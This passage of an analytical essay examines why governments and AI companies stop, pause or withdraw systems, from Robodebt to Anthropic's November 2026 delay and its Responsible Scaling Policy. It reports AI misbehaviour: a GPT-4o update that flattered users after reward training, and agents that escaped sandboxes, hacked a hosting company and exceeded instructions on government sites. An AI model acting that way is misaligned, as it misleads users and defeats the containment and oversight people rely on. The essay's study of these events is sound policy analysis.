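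British officials have ended AI projects with much less publicity. By January 2025 they had dropped at least six prototypes for the welfare system, including one to help staff guide jobseekers into work. Claimants had never relied on these tools, so hardly anyone outside government had reason to object.

### Courts, the press, elections and pilots

The four main cases differ greatly in how long a warning took to produce a stop:

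| Case | Technology | Time to the stop | What led to it | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | Five years from the first legal advice | Lawsuits | Mostly officials in formal findings; ministers also faced public criticism |
| Exam grades | Statistical formula | Four days from the results | Public protest | The head of the regulator and a senior civil servant |
| Smart Check | Machine learning | 20 months from the Participation Council's objection | Pilot results | Nobody prominent |
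| Edinburgh supercomputer | Computer hardware | About a month from the election | A new government's budget decisions | Each party blamed the other |

Courts can end a system that ministers are determined to keep, but they act slowly and only if someone sues. Agencies can also settle a case to prevent a ruling that would apply to everyone, as Robodebt's managers tried to do. In Michigan, the automated system MiDAS wrongly accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and Ng reports that the state did not agree to stop using the system's automated functions without human review until a 2017 settlement. Like Robodebt, MiDAS brought in money, more than $60 million in four years. A court order may help a minister who privately wants to stop a system, because she can tell colleagues that the law leaves her no choice.

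Heavy press coverage of Robodebt in Australia in early 2017 led ministers to attack the people complaining, while in England a few days of coverage ended the exam formula. One likely explanation is how the public saw the victims. The royal commission criticised politicians for portraying welfare recipients as a burden on taxpayers, and Robodebt's defenders could say they were recovering public money from people who did not deserve it. Nobody could plausibly make that argument about 18-year-olds who had lost university places. But England also had a ready replacement for the formula, which made it easier to give in to critics, so public sympathy may not be the only reason for the difference.

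Ministers in a new government do not have to defend their predecessors' decisions, which fits the experimental evidence that people are more willing to abandon projects they did not choose. But this freedom can make good projects as easy to cancel as bad ones. A new leader from the same party may not have the same freedom. Robodebt began under Tony Abbott, expanded under Malcolm Turnbull and continued under Morrison, all prime ministers from the same party. Labor, in opposition throughout, set up the royal commission after winning power in 2022.

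We cannot tell from these cases which influence matters most. They differ in several ways at once, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened. They all come from wealthy democracies with independent courts and a free press. Three of them involved no machine learning, and in none did officials have to decide whether to halt a system that might become dangerous in ways they could not yet observe. There is also little evidence here about officials who suffered for stopping a system early, because a successful early stop seldom leads to a public inquiry.

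Pilots do not always make a system easy to stop. Robodebt had pilots, as Smart Check did, but the department launched the full scheme without properly evaluating them. Those trials, in 2015, showed that only about 40% of the people contacted got in touch with the department, which meant that most would probably have debts calculated by averaging. The City of Amsterdam, by contrast, had said in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. It had also chosen its measures of bias and accuracy beforehand, and an elected official had to report the results to a council whose members were ready to criticise him.

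## What happened when AI companies paused, delayed or withdrew models?

AI companies have usually paused or withdrawn a model after a fault became public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who led the companies in most of these cases, still had their jobs at the end of November 2026. But they stopped models only briefly or in narrow ways, so their cases cannot show what would happen to a chief executive who ordered a long halt.

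### Three withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI took GPT-4o, or a version of it, out of ChatGPT three times in ten months. In late April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users posted examples online. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

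On 2 May OpenAI published an account of the warnings it had missed. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. It released the update based on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken another reward that had been limiting it.

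A manager who held the update back would have had to defend a tester's unease against good scores and satisfied users, and nobody outside the company would have seen the flattery she prevented. Withdrawing the update after release was easier to defend because anyone could see the flattery by then. It was also easy to do, because the company had been running the earlier version the week before.

Google had faced similar ridicule in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after the model drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, expected the feature back within weeks, but Google took six months to begin restoring it.

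OpenAI's next withdrawal met immediate protest. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day without notice, this time to simplify its product rather than to correct a fault. Many people had built their work around GPT-4o or felt attached to it. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. Some of these users missed the same warmth that OpenAI had found excessive in April, which suggests that a company withdrawing a model for safety may face the most resistance from the people it is trying to protect.

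OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but only 0.1% still chose the model on a given day, and paying subscribers had had six months to get used to its successors. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides, which OpenAI contested. OpenAI gave low use as its reason for retiring the model, but the lawsuits must have made keeping it look riskier than in August 2025.

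### Pauses after AI agents escaped their limits

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during testing. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI also slowed the release of new models.

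Two weeks was not long enough to contain OpenAI's agents, though it may be long enough to fix a known security hole. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agents escaped a sandbox again in September, despite security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models.

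This time OpenAI gave no date for restarting. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. This warning probably makes the next pause easier to order, since voters in the experiments on changes of position disliked inconsistency, and a company that pauses after saying it would is being consistent. Altman had also given a justification for pausing ten days earlier, when he argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety and not business pressure must determine how fast the company moves.

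He had little support from the White House. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. Neither company needed Trump's permission to pause, but an executive who pauses voluntarily can expect little help from such a president if the decision goes wrong.

Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it had paused only some of its training and testing over the summer. After three incidents that it had made public in July, it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. Axios reports that one of the incidents involved an outside company's test environment that was misconfigured and left open to the internet.

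By the time Anthropic told the public about these pauses, it had resumed most of the reinforcement learning, so investors and customers had no chance to press for an early end to them. OpenAI had announced its own pause first, which meant Anthropic did not have to explain why it alone was slowing down. This made the pauses safer for the people who ordered them, whether or not they planned it that way, but outsiders could not check the pauses while they were happening. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

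A US government order in June had also forced Anthropic's executives to keep the company's best models off the market for 20 days, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. A chief executive who obeys a government order loses revenue but does not have to defend the choice to stop. Amodei did not have this protection in November because there was no order.

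### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. No incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

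Amodei announced other measures at the same time. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic had halted the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and this had delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment, security and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people working on model abilities. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

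Whenever Anthropic trains a model more capable than any before it, the company will now wait 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's delay was partial. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reproduces a footnote from a TechCrunch report in which Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research would continue and would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers also kept the models they already had. No rule required the delay, because by February Anthropic had dropped its original safety policy's promise to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes.

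The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following an initial public offering (IPO) that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. In September, Karpf (2026) had complained in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". By announcing the delay after the IPO, Amodei avoided any risk that it would reduce the amount raised. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says only that the company decided "recently", so it may have decided before or after the shares went on sale.

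A listing also makes a pause riskier in one respect, because Amodei's shareholders can now see how the share price responds to his decisions every trading day. Investors in a private company learn what their shares are worth only occasionally.

### Investors, rivals and critics

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day it announced a six-week delay for safety. They had fallen below their listing price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. The case shows that a chief executive can announce such a delay without the share price collapsing the same day.

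The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors rewarded the pause. An event study needs a long run of earlier prices, and the shares had traded on only six previous days. Some of the rise may have been a recovery from the previous week's fall. Investors may also have liked other parts of the essay, such as the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. One day's trading in one company's shares is not enough to show that AI differs from product recalls, where investors seemed to punish early action.

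OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the essay as echoing Amodei's concerns and notes that both companies have admitted that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The day before the essay appeared, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had attributed its latest model's gains to AI that improves AI. Rivals agreed with Amodei in public, but they could still use the six weeks to catch up.

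The delay may have hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than it would have earlier in the year. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post said that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, by a similar amount that autumn.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had done too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returned to a comparison he had made earlier, of the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be suggesting that the car slow to 50 km/h, while he himself thought it should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but thought that its standard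 of safety was still "woefully inadequate" and that it was still racing.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real, and asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Both points are reasonable, and an outsider cannot tell whether the delay was real without seeing how Anthropic planned to use its chips before it announced the delay.

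For a chief executive who has just ordered a pause, the least dangerous criticism is probably that he should do more. The people who could punish Amodei are large customers, shareholders and directors, who seldom publish their objections. People who write about AI risk do not sit on Anthropic's board or buy much of its computing service.

### What made these stops possible

The company cases differ in what set them off and in how much the company gave up:

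| Reversal | Trigger | What the company gave up | Explanation | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery that users could see | An update only days old | A detailed account of missed warnings | Criticism of the release, little objection to the rollback |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | A model many users liked | A simpler product | Protest, then restoration for paying users |
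| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Falling use | A model with few remaining users | Most people had moved on | Protest, but the retirement went ahead |
| OpenAI training, summer and September 2026 | Agents that escaped their limits | Training time on its most advanced models | A need for stronger safeguards | Calls for slower and more predictable development |
| Some Anthropic training and tests, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Time to add monitoring and secure sandboxes | Calls for outside verification |
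| Anthropic pretraining, November 2026 | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks on its next model | A higher standard of safety | A rise in the shares; critics wanted more |

A visible fault did most to make stopping easier in the April rollback and in OpenAI's training pauses. When users can quote the flattery or a hacked company has confirmed the attack, a chief executive does not have to prove that stopping is worthwhile. In the earlier model of blame, the fault raises *a*, the share of blame for carrying on. A visible fault can also lead a company to stop unnecessarily, because the most embarrassing fault is not always the most dangerous.

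Having a fallback lowered C, the cost of stopping. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in a day, and a company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. Google had no acceptable way to produce images of people when it suspended that feature, and its users waited six months. In August 2025 OpenAI offered a replacement for GPT-4o that was better by most technical measures, but users did not accept it. A fallback has to satisfy its users, and test scores don't reliably predict whether it will.

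The companies also limited what they stopped. Anthropic stopped the riskier reinforcement learning in the summer and left the rest running, and in November it delayed the next model while continuing smaller experiments. A date or condition for restarting makes a pause easier to explain, because investors can estimate how much it will cost. "January, if we are satisfied" is more useful to them than OpenAI's promise to wait until it is confident. But a date also makes the delay harder to extend, since staff and investors will expect training to begin in January.

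It is harder to tell whether a leader's secure position mattered. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within the week, so by 2026 he had reason to think he could keep his job after an unpopular decision. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and the November delay was consistent with his public calls since September for a slower pace. But an executive who is too weak to order a pause will probably never announce one, so nearly all public cases come from leaders who expected to keep their jobs.

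Amodei also expects caution to earn some credit. He writes that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He calls the resulting competition a "Race to the Top". If a delay helps a company attract and keep scarce researchers, that benefit offsets part of what the company loses by delaying.

### How much a feasible pause achieves

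A company can pause without much harm to itself because the pause changes very little. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial is consistent with Lifland's estimate. Amodei was comparing the delay with the few months that separate American developers, and Anthropic could lose its lead if a model arrives six weeks late. Lifland was estimating when AI will become dangerous, which depends on research as well as on the date of one training run. The research continued, which made the delay less of a setback for Anthropic but also removed most of its effect on when AI will become dangerous.

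Lifland's group expects the 14-day wait, which nobody outside the company would notice, to have a larger effect than the delay in pretraining, because the wait applies to each new frontier model while the pretraining delay happens once. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

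Even so, repeated 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by less than their combined length. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of models. Six waits would add 84 days if all research stopped each time, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this using the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two." At 2.5 days each, it would take 146 delays like the one in November to gain one year.

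These forecasts depend on a model of something that has never happened, and the medians come from a wide range of possible results. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, it may considerably reduce the risk of theft without changing any of the forecast dates. A hundred engineers working on security and alignment for six weeks would do about 600 weeks of work, and most of them will presumably stay longer than that. This kind of benefit depends less on the length of the pause than on what the company finishes during it.

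OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution about that benefit. The company paused, worked on security, resumed, and had another escape within weeks. The first pause may still have prevented something worse, but OpenAI evidently restarted before its safeguards were good enough. Pressure to restart is probably strongest when a company has announced how long a pause will last, because staff and investors start to plan around the end date.

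Lifland would prefer the industry to pause AI research altogether while governments negotiate, but he sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice. A company that has done it once knows which teams it affects and what it costs, and could extend it with less argument. Small pauses could instead give executives a reputation for prudence, so that they feel less need to order a large one. Anthropic's January review will give some early evidence. Extending the delay would be harder for Amodei than announcing it was, because he would have to admit that the safety work had fallen behind and ask shareholders for more time after rivals had had six weeks to gain on him.

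## Can rules and promises made in advance make stopping easier?

A trigger agreed in advance can make a stop easier to defend, provided that the people who set it cannot easily suspend it when it takes effect. The trigger can require a full stop, or only a review or a new safeguard. Boards find a trigger easiest to approve before anyone knows who will lose from it. In January, for example, every director can support a rule that training stops if a model disables its own monitoring, because no project is in danger yet. If a model does this in September, the chief executive can say she is applying a rule the whole board approved. Without the rule, she would have to ask the directors to vote against a colleague's project and disappoint customers who are waiting for it.

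In the earlier comparison, the decision maker faced 90 units of blame for stopping and 60 for continuing. A trigger can lower her share of the blame for stopping (s), because other people approved the rule, and raise her share of the blame for continuing (a), because people would remember that she overrode it. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and a rises from 0.3 to 0.5, she faces 50 units for stopping and 100 for continuing. But if everyone knows she can waive the trigger with a short memo, they will treat a stop as her own choice, and s will hardly fall.

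### Automatic cuts and deliberate threats

Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, describes two ways politicians use triggers. In one, called "government by autopilot", a law changes a programme by a fixed formula once some condition occurs, unless the legislature votes to prevent it. The politicians want the change but hope voters won't connect it with them when it happens. Several European countries have laws of this kind that cut pensions, or raise contributions or the retirement age, as people live longer and pension finances worsen.

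Politicians use the other method, "feet to the fire", when they cannot agree on what to do. They schedule an automatic outcome so unpleasant that they will have to agree on an alternative first. In 2011 the US Congress and President Obama scheduled about $1.2 trillion in automatic spending cuts over ten years, known as sequestration, to take effect unless a bipartisan committee found a better way to reduce the deficit, but the committee failed to do so.

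The main weakness of both methods is that people who can set a rule can usually suspend it. Weaver notes that Swedish and German politicians softened their automatic pension cuts before elections, although they did not remove them entirely. Germany suspended part of its formula for 2008 and 2009 and held a federal election in September 2009. In the United States, Obama and congressional Republicans postponed the spending cuts due in January 2013 until March. In April, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, and within days Congress passed a law that let the aviation agency end the leave.

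These rules still had some effect. Most of the 2013 cuts went ahead, and pensioners in Sweden and Germany lost some of what the formulas would have taken. The flight delays suggest that an exemption from an AI trigger is likely to go to a large customer whose losses are immediate and easy to see.

Weaver also considers such rules blunt, because across-the-board cuts take no account of differences between programmes. A trigger based on one test score could likewise stop a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. He thinks politicians should avoid the threat method as much as possible, partly because American suppliers cut production and investment while they waited to see what would happen. He also points out that an automatic rule requires agreement beforehand on both the trigger and its consequence, which is difficult for two hostile parties but should be easier for the directors of one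 company.

### The Nunn–McCurdy law

The United States has applied a trigger to expensive weapons since 1982. The Nunn–McCurdy Act, named after a senator and a congressman, requires the defence department to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapons programme rises too far. It sets two levels:

| Breach | Growth over the current estimate | Growth over the original estimate | Consequence |
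|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The department notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The department terminates the programme unless the defence secretary certifies it |

Either kind of growth is enough, so a missile originally expected to cost $100 million is in critical breach at $150 million, even if the department has since raised its estimate. Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in 2006 because officials had been able to avoid a breach by adopting a higher baseline.

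A 2009 law made termination the default after a critical breach. To save the programme, the secretary must certify that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme has higher priority than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. The department's independent cost office judges the new estimate. The department must also restructure any programme it keeps.

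Terminations are rare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2011 that 47 major programmes had breached the limits 74 times since 1997, with 39 of those breaches critical. The programmes that ended after a critical breach include a naval missile defence system in 2001, an army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009. The law let officials end the first two by declining to certify them.

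The law clearly leads to public justification of a programme more often than to its termination. The low number of terminations does not prove that the law is weak, since managers may control costs to stay below the limits, and some of the programmes that survived probably deserved to.

The Sentinel missile, which will replace the US Air Force's Minuteman III, shows how much cost growth a programme can survive. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach, with unit costs at least 37% above the estimate. By July the defence department expected the programme to cost about $141 billion, 81% more than it had estimated in 2020. The department certified Sentinel anyway, saying that the missile was essential and that no cheaper option would meet the need. But it also withdrew approval for the programme in its existing form and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. In early 2026 the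 Air Force was aiming to regain approval by the end of the year.

The breach may not have been a good reason to cancel Sentinel, because cost growth is weak evidence of whether a country needs a weapon. But it did force a senior official to sign the decision to continue. An AI trigger would be harder to enforce. Officials found ways to manipulate unit cost even though an accountant can check it, and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

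### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It requires no measurement, and it means that those who want the law or programme to continue have to act. This should help a politician who wants it to stop and can let it expire, since people judge harmful omissions less severely than harmful acts.

The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic rifles had a ten-year sunset clause. It lapsed in September 2004 without any legislator having to vote for repeal. The large tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were also set to expire, at the end of 2010. Congress extended them that year for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes for most Americans, and voters would have noticed. A sunset clause therefore seems to offer little protection from blame when many people would feel the loss directly.

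Texas has applied the idea to its state agencies since the late 1970s. Most come up for review about every 12 years and expire unless the legislature renews them. The legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 others elsewhere, but it has renewed most of those it reviewed, usually with changes.

A city could do the same with an automated welfare system by approving it for two years and requiring a new vote, based on its error rates, to keep it. Under that rule, Robodebt would have come up for renewal in 2018, a year before the solicitor-general's advice ended it. Cabinet might well have renewed it, but ministers would have had an occasion to ask for legal advice. A useful system could also lapse because the council is busy or one faction blocks the vote.

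### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise of this kind in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, when no other AI company had such a policy. It listed levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. GovAI, a research organisation, quotes Anthropic describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels."

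The policy had an escape clause from the beginning. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate. This meant that ordinary competition could release the company from its promise and, according to GovAI, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

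The trigger did work at one level. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards that the policy required, including filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards. But it is much easier for a company to keep a promise to add safeguards it can build in time than a promise to pause.

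In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with these safeguards, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision. It reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from users who got around a model's filters than from an employee who stole the model. That may be right, but the change shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just as it takes effect.

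The next levels would have been much more expensive. They would have meant protecting models from theft by the most capable governments, and the research institute RAND had concluded that the highest level of security it defined was not yet possible. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It judged that its newest model had not, but voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the entry-level threshold and the general promise to pause.

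### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge while slower and better studies remained inconclusive. American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic added in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

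Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the promise to pause discouraged the honest assessments it depended on. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on schedule. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove it.

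An example with invented numbers shows when Karnofsky would be right. Suppose a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Under a rule that requires a pause, the company admits the crossing 20% of the time, so it pauses in 20% of such cases. Under a rule that requires only a public report, the company admits it 90% of the time, and the resulting alarm leads to a pause in a third of those cases, or 30% overall, so the softer rule produces more pauses. But if an independent tester raised the rate of admission under the strict rule to 60%, the strict rule would produce twice as many pauses as the softer one. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest when a company tests its own models.

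He also doubts that a public report would cause much alarm. Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards because it could not show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if the company had paused in that position, it would have looked alarmist and its rivals would have gained. That weakens the case for the softer rule as well as the strict one, because reports might lead to pauses far less than a third of the time.

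GovAI set out three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other safeguards. GovAI's researchers preferred the last option, though their first reaction to the new policy had been negative. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expected the change to make the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

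### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise that had won it trust. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of both safety researchers and advocates of faster AI development.

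The company's defenders can point out that the escape clause was always public and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But GovAI notes that many people believed the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The charge is therefore fairer as a criticism of the impression Anthropic gave than of what it wrote. Anthropic received credit for the promise for more than two years, then withdrew the promise when its leaders thought they might have to keep it within the next two years.

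Breaking the promise does not seem to have cost Anthropic much money. Its record share sale went ahead, and trading began the day after the statement appeared. The company mainly lost goodwill among former allies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) connects the company's November delay with this mounting criticism. If the criticism influenced Amodei, the broken promise may still have led to a pause, though he has not cited the criticism as a reason.

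### What the policy requires now

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. These changes affected the trigger or the pause most:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Exception extended to rivals without equivalent safeguards |
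| 3.0 | February 2026 | General promise removed; delays promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown in progress |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two promises to delay, both for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If instead every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In any other case, it would "strongly consider"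 a pause.

Neither promise covers the situation people worry about most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The threshold for automated research is also hard to apply, because someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI. Anthropic defines the threshold partly as a doubling of the rate of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include AI's own contribution. Suppose that developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, for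 an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, the threshold is not met.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document published with its newest model on 9 November had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

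The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company would be more candid once it could be candid without having to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to choose between pausing and using its escape clause, nine days before its shares began trading. But its models had also improved greatly since February, and companies that sell shares face legal penalties for misleading investors. Either fact could explain the declaration without his theory.

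Under Anthropic's current policy, the declaration calls for security projects, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and risk reports that outsiders review, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Three weeks later, in a separate decision, Anthropic announced the six-week delay described in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei calls the measures he announced that day first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", so some may become rules.

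Goals with dates have partly replaced the pause. In February, Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would be at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to be enough to make staff take such goals seriously. He compares them to a runner who goes faster by trying for a personal best than for a world record. The comparison makes sense for safeguards that a company knows how to build, but a company that sets its own goals can also choose easy ones. GovAI complains that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework."

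### Pause clauses at other companies

By early 2026, 11 other companies had published frameworks similar to Anthropic's, by GovAI's count. Several include some form of pause. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, provided for pausing a model's release or further development if the model reached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing a model if it judged the risk critical and could not reduce it.

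OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "high" capability, and during development once capability becomes "critical". If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first announce the change publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are more demanding than a private decision to relax the rules, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

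So far these clauses have had little visible effect on training. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed escapes by its agents, and no threshold set in advance appears in public accounts of the pauses. A written threshold may have influenced private discussions, but a rule protects an executive from blame much less when nobody outside the company knows she is following it.

### Designing a trigger that holds

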